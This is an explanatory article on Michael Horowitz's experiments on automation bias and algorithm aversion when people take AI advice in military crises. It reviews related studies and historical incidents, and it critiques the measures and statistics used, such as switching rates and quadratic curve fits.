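# Michael Horowitz's experiments on automation bias and AI in crisis decisions

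## Trusting a machine's advice too much or too little

Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how new technology changes war and international politics. He has run a series of experiments on how people use advice from artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about military threats. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, asked American national security practitioners how AI affected their choices in a crisis. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with the help of a recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a preprint, compared some of those answers with answers from cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. From 2022 to 2024, Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defense and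 directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

The two later studies concern two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that one ought to follow it. Calibrated reliance lies between them and means following advice only as far as its accuracy justifies. In a 2026 interview, the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz illustrated automation bias with an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time. People who treat it as if it were right 90 or 95 percent of the time have automation bias. He added that the danger grows as algorithms improve. People soon stop relying on an algorithm that is right only half the time, but when one is right nine times out of ten, they find it hard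 to challenge the one time it is wrong.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Whether someone trusts a machine too much or too little depends on how good its advice is, so changing an answer after hearing that advice is not by itself evidence of bias. Suppose a person identifies a blurred aircraft as hostile, and a decision aid (a human analyst or AI system whose recommendation the person may accept or reject) identifies it as friendly. Switching to the aid's answer corrects a mistake if the aircraft is friendly but creates one if it is hostile.

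Anna and Ben, two invented people, each go through 100 rounds in which the aid contradicts their first answer. The aid is right in 60 rounds and wrong in 40. The names of the four outcomes below come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

| | Follows the advice | Rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right (60 rounds)** | Correct AI reliance: Anna 45, Ben 30 | Incorrect self-reliance: Anna 15, Ben 30 |
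| **Advice wrong (40 rounds)** | Over-reliance: Anna 5, Ben 20 | Correct self-reliance: Anna 35, Ben 20 |

Anna and Ben each changed their first answer after seeing the recommendation in 50 of 100 rounds, so both had a switching rate of 50 percent. But Anna finished with 80 right answers and Ben with 50.

Researchers still have a good reason to count switches. If they counted agreement instead, they would credit the aid with answers that people would have given anyway, a problem that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. But the switching rate does not distinguish Anna from Ben. When Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, they excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, which left 22 papers. Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured switching, although they also randomly varied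 whether the advice was correct.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, filled in a table of this kind with real people. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model that was right in 75 percent of cases. Those who saw only the model's overall verdict decided correctly 61.8 percent of the time. Another group also saw what the model made of the photographs and of the technical data separately, with reasons, and reached 66.9 percent. That looks like better judgment until one reads the cells. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, while rejection of wrong advice fell, less certainly, from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. The second group had mostly just agreed more often with a model that was usually right. (Either group would have scored 75 percent by accepting everything.)

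A person can also follow wrong advice for good reasons. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish grading by outcome, as the table does, from grading by strategy, where deferring is appropriate if the person can expect the AI to do better than they would. They imagine a human who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the human is unsure and defers to the AI on one of its rare errors, the choice is a mistake by the first standard but sensible by the second. Horowitz's 80 percent algorithm belongs with the second standard, which depends on known accuracy.

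The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. By outcome, Ben over-relied on the aid in 20 rounds. But if he could not tell good advice from bad, and both kinds of mistake were equally serious, his best policy was to accept every recommendation and get 60 answers right instead of 50. By that standard, he followed the aid too rarely. He fell a further 20 answers short of Anna because he failed to tell one situation from another. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring these two losses separately.

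### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Automation bias produces commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice from a system, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates both with examples from aviation. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75 percent complied. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same commission error. A pilot on autopilot would make an omission error by letting the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

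In both cases, evidence against the machine was available, and Jovchevski and colleagues call an error automation bias only when this is true. They exclude evidence that operators could not reasonably have found, for instance because their workload was impossible. They call the bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong when people attend to it but follow the machine anyway.

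Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. The example of the strong form is a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count only those 38 cases, about 7 percent of the estimates, as automation bias, while a plain switching rate would include all 67, or 12 percent.

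Jovchevski and colleagues address the objection that an expert who is unsure of an estimate acts reasonably in deferring. They reply that trust is well calibrated only if it matches the system's real performance, however confident the user feels. That is fair, but they pick out the 38 cases by their outcomes, a kind of grading that Fok and Weld object to. The overall balance of the 67 cases is stronger evidence, because changing their minds hurt these experts more often than it helped them.

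### The Patriot accidents and Iran Air 655

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew in the Tornado case saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming directly at them. They queried the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe", a device that identifies friendly aircraft), got no response, and fired in line with their rules of engagement. According to a ministerial statement to the British Parliament (Hansard, 2004), the Board of Inquiry found that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, and that contributory factors included the failure of the Tornado's IFF and the wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles.

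Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, put more weight on the US Army as an organization. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, critics faulted its training for relying on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged operators to trust the system without question. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the operators showed automation bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues also cite the accidents as examples of it. But the Tornado is an awkward example by Jovchevski and colleagues' own condition. FlightGlobal reported that the newly trained operators had less than a minute to decide while monitoring up to 50 tracks, and the one check that might have saved the aircraft returned no result.

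The opposite case dates from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. Navy training had taught them to put human decisions ahead of the system's. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected the correct output, while Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write more cautiously, in an earlier paper, that the crew apparently failed to recognize it. If so, the disaster fits algorithm aversion only loosely, since people have to take in advice before they can reject it.

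### What research outside the military had found

Accidents like these are few, and most of the experimental evidence comes from civilian work. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published since 2015, 11 of them on health care and, by its count, five on national security. Some effects are very large. When an AI gave wrong suggestions to 27 radiologists reading mammograms, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the inexperienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

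Professional experience was the most consistent protection across the studies, and putting effort into checking the advice also helped. The AI's explanations often did not help, and could strengthen misplaced trust when the advice was wrong. In one experiment on judging a defendant's guilt, participants who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to follow its errors. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have reduced their reliance on it.

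Three of the 35 studies, including one with 124 police officers, did not find automation bias. In those studies, people accepted the recommendations that matched what they already thought. Romeo and Conti doubt that this rules out automation bias, because in other experiments people followed wrong advice from a source they had rated poorly.

The most common measure of automation bias in the review was agreement with wrong advice (the lower left cell of the table), whereas Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers. Their study also supplied about 9,000 of the review's 19,774 participants, while most of the other studies had a few hundred or fewer.

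### Why political scientists use survey experiments

How people use a machine's advice is harder to study in international crises than in hospitals, where researchers can watch radiologists read thousands of scans. Crises are rare, no two are alike, and governments often keep the records secret for decades. Researchers also cannot give one president an AI adviser and withhold it from the next to see what changes.

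A survey experiment gets around this by using an invented crisis. Respondents read a scenario, and each is randomly assigned one version of it. The groups should therefore be alike on average in age, politics and temperament, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the difference between the versions. In the preprint of their nine-country study, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) kept the description of the decision aid identical except for the words identifying it as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, so any gap between those two groups reflects which one gave the advice. They cite earlier survey experiments on the "democratic peace", the observation that democracies rarely fight each other, and on "audience costs", the penalty leaders face at home for backing down from a threat.

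The method establishes how a change in the scenario changes people's answers. It cannot reproduce the fear of an incoming missile, a chain of command or the knowledge that a wrong answer kills someone, and the Vincennes case suggests that these strongly affect decisions.

Much also depends on who takes part in the experiments. Horowitz and Kahn used members of the general public. They argue that relatively junior personnel would be the ones identifying aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from other people at this task. They also cite research in which the public proved a good proxy for elites. The later comparison with cadets tests part of these assumptions. More senior people decide whether to use force at all. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg turned to national security practitioners to study that subject because, according to the Cato Institute's summary of their work,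 theories of how states behave often rest on what leaders perceive or misperceive about a rival.

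## How AI changes experts' decisions in a crisis

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg ran two survey experiments about crises between states with American national security experts. In the first scenario, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than human analysts, had examined their side's intelligence. In the second, an accident involving a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only human operators were involved. The abstract gives the direction of both effects but not their size or uncertainty.

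The two results also differ because the first concerns a choice and the second concerns a judgment about what a rival deserves. Shulman, in a profile of Lin-Greenberg for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes the experts in the second experiment as more likely to retaliate. That description goes further than the abstract, because someone can believe that a rival deserves punishment and still decide that a strike is too dangerous.

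### Why experts might hold back

The experts may have thought that AI makes more mistakes than human analysts, or they may have trusted the two equally but been unwilling to take responsibility for a strike based on AI analysis. They would have given the same survey answer in either case.

An official may hold back from attacking when a warning comes from AI because she has less confidence in the warning or because she requires more confidence before acting. Suppose she normally attacks only if she thinks a report of an imminent attack is at least 80 percent likely to be correct. When human analysts send the report, she puts it at 85 percent and attacks. If the same report comes from an algorithm and she distrusts AI, she may put it at 70 percent and hold back. Or she may still put it at 85 percent but hold back because she wants to be 90 percent sure before risking lives based on an algorithm's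 report.

Researchers can use random assignment to show that replacing human analysts with AI changed the decision, but they can't tell from the two groups' decisions alone which of the official's two numbers changed. To find out, they could also ask respondents how likely the report is to be correct, or tell some of them how accurate both the AI and the analysts are.

Some outside evidence supports the explanation based on responsibility. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to wait. But she has that reason whether a person or an AI analyzed the intelligence, so it explains the gap between AI and human analysts only if a mistaken strike looks worse when an AI prompted it.

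The experts may also have said no because they wanted to know more about the system first. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that when experts in an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan were offered an AI assistant, they immediately asked for more information about it. Trust in military AI also seems to vary with people's predispositions, the stakes they perceive and the information the interface gives them, according to the abstract of a new study quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

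Whether the experts' caution counts as algorithm aversion depends on the definition. Some researchers use the term for any preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, even without clear evidence about which performs better, and the experts' caution may well fit that definition. A stricter definition requires evidence that the algorithm deserves to be followed, so caution alone doesn't meet it. If a scenario gives no accuracy for either source, respondents have to guess. Someone who guesses that AI is right 70 percent of the time and human analysts 85 percent is being consistent when she treats the AI's report more carefully. If the scenario had given accuracies of 95 percent for the AI and 85 percent for the analysts, the same caution would look much more like aversion in the strict sense, though it could still reflect a view about who should answer for killing people, which no accuracy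 figure would settle. A gap between the two groups could also arise if experts judge AI about right but trust human analysts too much.

### Why a machine's accident might deserve retaliation

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg interpret their second result as a sign that practitioners forgive AI systems less readily than humans who make similar mistakes. Lin-Greenberg suggested to Shulman that the experts may have been angry at the rival for delegating a life-or-death decision to a machine. On this account, the experts blame the government that deployed the weapon. A government can blame a human operator who misreads a screen, but it has nobody comparable to blame when software makes the mistake, and it chose to field the software long before the accident.

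Even an expert who isn't angry might also favor retaliation, to prevent another accident. A rival can dismiss a careless operator, but faulty software may be running on every weapon of the same type, and a strike could push the rival to withdraw it.

People do not always judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers forgave a brand more readily when a marketing algorithm had made the error than when a person had, because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind. This effect weakened when the algorithm used machine learning, seemed human or did a subjective task. An AI-enabled weapon may well fall under these exceptions, and a marketing error is far less serious than the deaths of soldiers.

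Comparing accidents involving an AI-enabled weapon with those involving human operators cannot show whether experts blame the rival for deploying the weapon, dislike machine error, or want to prevent more accidents. Further versions of the scenario could help distinguish these motives. If the experts blamed the rival for recklessness, they should be more lenient when it had tested the weapon thoroughly and found it safer than human operators. If they objected to delegating the decision to fire, good test results should matter less, and whether a human had approved the shot should matter more. If they wanted to prevent another accident, they should be less inclined to retaliate once the rival had grounded every weapon of that type.

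### One crisis in which both effects operate

In a hypothetical crisis, American troops are stationed near a rival's border. On Monday, an AI system that examines satellite images reports that the rival is preparing rocket launchers to fire on their base. The official in charge would have ordered a strike on the launchers if human analysts had sent the same report, but she waits because it came from AI. The launchers turn out to be part of an exercise. On Thursday, one of the rival's AI-enabled drones mistakes an American supply convoy for a hostile column and kills four soldiers. The official orders a strike on the drone's base because a machine made the mistake. She would have demanded an apology and compensation instead if a human operator had made it.

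Which effect matters more depends on the size of each and on how often accidents happen. The following numbers are invented. The official strikes the launchers in 50 of 100 such crises when relying on human analysts and in 40 of 100 when relying on AI. Accidents happen only in crises where she does not strike. She retaliates for 40 percent of accidents involving only human operators and 60 percent of those involving AI.

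| | Human analysts, human-operated weapons | AI analysis, AI-enabled weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on the launchers | 50 | 40 |
| Retaliation if accidents follow in 10% of the remaining crises | 2 | 3.6 |
| **Total uses of force** | **52** | **43.6** |
| Retaliation if accidents follow in 80% of the remaining crises | 16 | 28.8 |
| **Total uses of force** | **66** | **68.8** |

With these numbers, AI reduces the use of force unless accidents follow in more than about 63 percent of the crises in which she held back. A larger effect on retaliation, or a smaller one on restraint, would lower that threshold. The table also assumes that human-operated and AI-enabled weapons have the same number of accidents, which may not be true.

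In a real crisis, both effects could also influence a single decision. Suppose it is unclear who killed the four soldiers, and an American AI system concludes that the rival's drone did it. The official now has a reason to be angrier about the attack and a reason to be more cautious about the evidence. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's separate results for the two effects do not establish which would be stronger.

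### AI as a tool and AI in charge

Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, comparing crises with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool and with AI that could make decisions on its own. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much more as people do in a traditional crisis. The school's summary gives no effect sizes.

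Whyte's result fits awkwardly with Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's first experiment, in which experts showed restraint even though the AI only analyzed intelligence, a role closer to Whyte's tool than to his AI in charge. If distrust of what AI produces were enough to cause restraint, we would expect Whyte's participants to have hesitated over the tool too. Their hesitation when the AI had authority points more toward worries about responsibility. But Whyte attributes it to several uncertainties at once, about what the AI can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. He also argues that having seen a technology before does not remove these uncertainties.

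In another simulation, Whyte gave the AI to the attacker. Almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals responded to a foreign government's interference in their country's election. One group faced human hackers, another faced AI-assisted hackers, and a third was told that a "strategic" AI program was directing the whole operation. According to the VCU Wilder School, the third group doubted its training, hesitated to act and asked for more intelligence than the others. Experience and education influenced how people responded to the AI-assisted hackers but made no difference against the strategic AI. The school lists participants from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, but Whyte (2025) mentions only decision-makers from across the United States in the abstract of a research note on the work.

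A small group of participants reacted the opposite way. They believed that AI could eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general, and they took risks and made decisions that contradicted their training. An average across all participants would hide this group, and an average in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiments would hide similar people if their sample included any.

A rival's use of AI thus made most of Whyte's professionals more hesitant, but it made Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts think retaliation was more deserved. Whyte's participants had to respond to an ongoing operation without knowing what the AI would do next, and that uncertainty may have made them more cautious. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts judged a past accident that had killed Americans, and anger over the deaths may have outweighed any such caution.

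In other crisis games, however, varying the states' AI capabilities had no observable effect on the players' strategy. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes these games.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

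In *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao describes an experiment that put 113 people in a similar position. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

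One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that Tao had manipulated but that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. For one of these groups, the AI was roughly right in all four practice crises. For the other, it gave a plainly unreasonable warning about one low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

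Among people whose AI had always been right, 31.4 percent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 percent of those without AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the AI fail. With 113 participants, these percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The estimate is rough because the groups are small, and a standard calculation puts the difference between the first two at about 3 to 40 percentage points.

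Tao asked for a probability as well as a decision, which helps to show how the AI changed people's minds. Participants tended to launch once they put the chance of a North Korean attack above roughly 61 percent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 percent was past that point. Participants whose AI had always been right raised their estimates. The AI had no secret information to justify this, because participants had the same 25 indicators. However, they had less than two minutes to read them, and the AI had been right four times before.

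Tao found that people were more willing to attack with AI advice than with no advice, while Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that people were less willing with AI advice than with advice from human analysts. Both findings can be correct. If 9 percent of people launched without advice, 31 percent on a warning from AI and 45 percent on the same warning from a human analyst, AI would encourage force in Tao's comparison and restrain it in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's. Tao's experiment had no group advised by humans, and Tao acknowledges that the effect may therefore be a general willingness to follow credible advice, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for it.

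Most participants were also amateurs. About 68 percent reported no significant relevant expertise, and 9 percent had a military affiliation. Tao gives reasons why real decision-makers might rely on AI less. For example, they might be more vigilant when the stakes are real and more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they might also rely on it more, because they would be under greater stress, face thousands of indicators they could not check themselves, and have years of good experience with the system instead of four rounds.

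Tao recommends training operators with simulated failures, since one such failure brought launches back to about the level of the group without AI. But the AI was wrong in the only test crisis, so people who had learned when to doubt it and people who had stopped listening to it altogether would both have done well. The experiment needed another crisis, in which the AI was right and the indicators looked harmless, to distinguish the two groups.

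## How knowledge of AI affects reliance on its advice

In Tao's experiment, people who had seen an AI system make one bad mistake were much less willing to launch missiles on its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people's general background in AI affects how far they follow a system they have never used.

### The predicted curve

Horowitz and Kahn define background in AI as knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They expected people with almost no background to distrust AI and show algorithm aversion. They expected people with a little to show automation bias, because they would know enough to feel they understand AI but not enough to recognize where it fails. People with a lot would come close to calibrated reliance.

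Horowitz and Kahn call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, which *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) defines as the tendency of people with low ability to overestimate that ability. By that definition, the people who know least should be the most overconfident, but Horowitz and Kahn expect them to be wary. Their curve is closer to the "beginner's bubble", which *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022) treats separately from the Dunning-Kruger effect.

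The idea of a bubble in beginners' confidence comes from Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), which Horowitz and Kahn cite. Participants learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases they formed theories full of errors and became more confident than their accuracy justified. Their confidence then leveled off while their performance slowly improved, but later began to rise again.

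Horowitz and Kahn assume that people who overestimate their understanding of AI will trust it too much. But Sanchez and Dunning measured people's confidence in their own judgment, and such people might instead be too quick to overrule AI. Horowitz and Kahn did not compare what respondents thought they knew about AI with what they actually knew, so even a clear rise and fall in reliance would not show that overconfidence caused it. Psychologists also disagree about what causes the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Skill and self-knowledge* reproduced the effect in an experiment but found that poor self-insight played little or no part in it.

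Horowitz and Kahn had three further hypotheses:

- People who trust AI in general should follow its advice more often.
- People should follow an aid more often, whether human or AI, if they hear that it has had more testing and training.
- People who are confident that they can do the task themselves should follow any aid less often.

### Ten aircraft

Suppose that Karin, a respondent in Sweden, takes the survey. She learns to tell her own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. She practices on five clear images with no time limit, finds out after each one whether she was right, and gets three right.

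Ten test rounds follow, each with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the first, part of the aircraft is obscured, and Karin answers that it is an enemy. A team member, described as an AI algorithm "still undergoing testing", then recommends "friendly". Karin sees her first answer again and can keep it or switch. In the next round, the advice might come from a human analyst with "extensive testing and training". In another, she reads that her team cannot reach her, and her first answer stands. The last five rounds are harder because one of the three features is completely hidden.

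Each round has one of nine conditions, chosen at random. One is a control without advice. In the other eight, the aid is human or AI, high-confidence (extensively tested and trained) or low-confidence (still being tested and trained), and right or wrong. After the tenth round, Karin answers questions about her background in AI and her trust in it.

### The sample and the AI background index

Polling firms ran the survey in 2022 with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. All nine governments had published national AI strategies. Horowitz and Kahn also wanted countries that mattered in international security and differed in region and political system.

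The AI background index runs from 0 to 1. Familiarity counts for two fifths and measures whether respondents have heard about AI from friends, family, the news or elsewhere. Experience counts for another two fifths and covers programming and the use of applications that the respondent recognizes as AI. Knowledge, measured by two quiz questions, counts for the remaining fifth. A respondent who scores 0.2 on familiarity, 0.3 on experience and 0.5 on knowledge has an index of 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.30, somewhat above the average of 0.23.

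Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge less weight because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both questions right. With this weighting, someone could score 0.8 without answering either question correctly, so a high score is better evidence that a person has been exposed to AI than that they understand it.

### How often people switched

Respondents switched their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated how the chance of switching after AI advice varied with respondents' background in AI, holding characteristics such as age, education and practice score constant. The estimated chance was 20 percent at the lowest value of the index of AI background, peaked at 25 percent and fell to 16 percent at the highest value.

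The three parts of the index showed similar curves. The curve for familiarity rose the most, from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent. The curve for knowledge rose from 22 to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent, but that last figure is based only on people with a perfect quiz score, and there were at most 25 of them.

How the aid's testing was described had a small effect. People switched 1.7 percentage points more often for a high-confidence AI than for a low-confidence one, and the difference for human analysts was 1.6 points. They switched most often for high-confidence analysts, but more often for low-confidence AI than for low-confidence analysts. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning.

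One regression in the preprint makes AI advice look 4.5 points more persuasive overall, but it covers all 90,160 rounds, so it seems to count the control rounds, in which nobody could switch, as rounds in which people chose not to. Counting them this way would by itself produce a gap of about 4.5 points.

Practice scores mattered more. People who had identified none of the practice aircraft correctly switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect scores. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since respondents knew how well they had done. But it also measures skill, and skilled people have fewer mistakes to correct. When the advice came from the high-confidence human analyst, however, respondents switched about 24 percent of the time whatever their score.

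The evidence on trust is less clear. In the raw averages, people with the least trust in AI switched answers less often on its advice, and the description of its testing made a substantial difference only to people with above-average trust. In the regression on the background index, however, the coefficient for "AI sentiment" is negative and only weakly significant, which goes against the hypothesis if higher values mean warmer attitudes. Respondents answered the trust questions after the task, so ten rounds of advice may have influenced their answers.

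### What a switching rate of 23 percent could mean

If all nine conditions were equally likely, which fits the number of rounds in each, the aid was right only half the time. It would then have contradicted people's first answers in about half of the rounds, however accurate those answers were. The average respondent identified 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly, or 53 percent, barely better than guessing.

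Suppose someone does equally well in 200 rounds with advice, first getting 106 right and 94 wrong, and the aid offers the correct answer in 47 of the 94. If she can tell good advice from bad perfectly, she switches in only those 47 rounds, a rate of 23.5 percent, and finishes with 153 right answers. Someone else with the same first answers could switch at random in 47 of the 100 rounds in which the aid contradicts him. His switching rate would be the same, but he would finish with only about 103 right answers. The observed 23 percent is therefore compatible with both perfect use of the advice and useless switching.

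The curve is ambiguous in the same way. The drop in switching among people with the most background in AI would reflect calibrated reliance if they were rejecting more bad advice, but they may instead be rejecting more advice of every kind.

In the harder rounds, following wrong advice may not be a bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could not check the answer by eye once a feature was completely hidden, so these rounds lack the contrary evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues require for a bias. The descriptions of the aids were also uninformative, because a high-confidence aid was wrong as often as a low-confidence one. Respondents could not have known this, so those who were unsure and followed the better-tested aid made a sensible choice.

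In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn come closest to separating good switches from bad ones. They score a change from a wrong answer to a right one as 100 and a change from right to wrong as 0. Among people who got fewer than three practice aircraft right, the accuracy of switches rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased, as their theory predicts. But the measure covers only switches, so a person who accepted one good recommendation and rejected three other good ones would still have a perfect score. The result suggests that people with more background switched at better moments, but it does not rule out that they also ignored more good advice.

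A later analysis by Kahn and colleagues offers less support. When they looked only at wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, AI background did not predict who followed it. But their sample was much smaller, with 870 rounds from cadets and young university-educated members of the public. They also tested only for a steady increase or decrease in reliance, which could miss a rise followed by a fall.

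### Where the fitted curve peaks

The predictions of 20, 25 and 16 percent come from a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds that a person switches. In the preprint, the background index has a coefficient of 1.289 and its square has a coefficient of −1.547. The calculation below is not Horowitz and Kahn's own, but it uses these coefficients and their 20 percent starting point. A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4, and the natural logarithm of 1/4 is −1.386. For an index value *x*, the curve is therefore:

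log-odds of switching = −1.386 + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

It peaks at *x* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42.

| AI background index | Change in log-odds from zero background | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.196 (median) | +0.19 | 23% |
| 0.313 (third quartile) | +0.25 | 24% |
| 0.417 (peak of the curve) | +0.27 | 25% |
| 0.86 (highest observed score) | −0.04 | 19% |
| 1.00 (no respondent) | −0.26 | 16% |

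The formula reproduces all three published predictions, but the 16 percent is for an index score of 1.0, which nobody reached. At the highest observed score, the formula gives a chance of about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. The preprint reports that score as 0.86 in one place and 0.90 in another, but both give about 19 percent. Horowitz and Kahn describe the same rise and leveling off in the abstract of the 2024 journal version but give no coefficients there, so this calculation applies to the 2023 preprint.

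Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.313, where the fitted curve is still rising. The raw averages instead peak near the mean score of 0.224, then fall and level off beyond 0.313. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the difference to control variables, adjustments for country and clustered standard errors. The first two could move the peak, but clustered standard errors change only the uncertainty around a curve. The regression also includes only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, apparently because many respondents had no recorded answer on politics or attitudes to AI.

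The location of the peak in reliance matters for someone like Karin, who scored 0.30. In the raw averages, people with slightly more background than she has rely on AI less, but on the fitted curve they rely on it slightly more.

### Why a squared term is weak evidence of a fall

A curve with a squared term cannot rise and then stay flat. If reliance rose steeply among people with little background and then leveled off, the best-fitting curve could still turn downward at high values, where there are few people to constrain the fit. In *Two Lines* (2018), the behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn showed that the usual test for a reversal can in some circumstances produce false positives 100 percent of the time. For example, it can indicate a reversal in a logarithmic curve, which never stops rising.

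In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found this problem in a study reporting that workers were most creative when they used AI moderately. On a seven-point scale of AI use, 38 percent of the workers scored between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10 percent scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the low scorers, the decline in creativity among heavy users disappeared, even though all of them were still in the data.

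The two-lines test avoids the problem by fitting one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. Researchers conclude there is a rise and fall only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down and both slopes are statistically significant. An algorithm chooses where to divide the data to strengthen the weaker of the two lines. The relationship need not consist of two straight lines, because each line only estimates the average slope in its range. In the creativity study, the test showed no significant reversal (p = 0.81).

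The test has been corrected once, after a reader found a case in which it gave false positives about 20 percent of the time because the data were noisier in one range than in the other (Simonsohn 2017, *Two-lines*). Using standard errors that allow for unequal noise fixed the problem. Lind and Mehlum (2010, *With or Without U?*) had earlier proposed a stricter test that keeps the squared term, but Simonsohn objects that it is valid only if the true relationship is exactly quadratic.

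Horowitz and Kahn's respondents also cluster at low values of AI background. Their squared term is statistically significant, but that does not establish that reliance falls among people with a strong background in AI. The decline has some support, because they registered their prediction before running the study and their raw averages, which are not fitted to a curve, also fall after the middle. But they do not report a test of that decline. The rise from 20 to 25 percent has better support, because most respondents are in that range. A two-lines test on the original data, run separately for right and wrong advice, would show whether people with the most background are less likely to follow only bad advice or advice in general.

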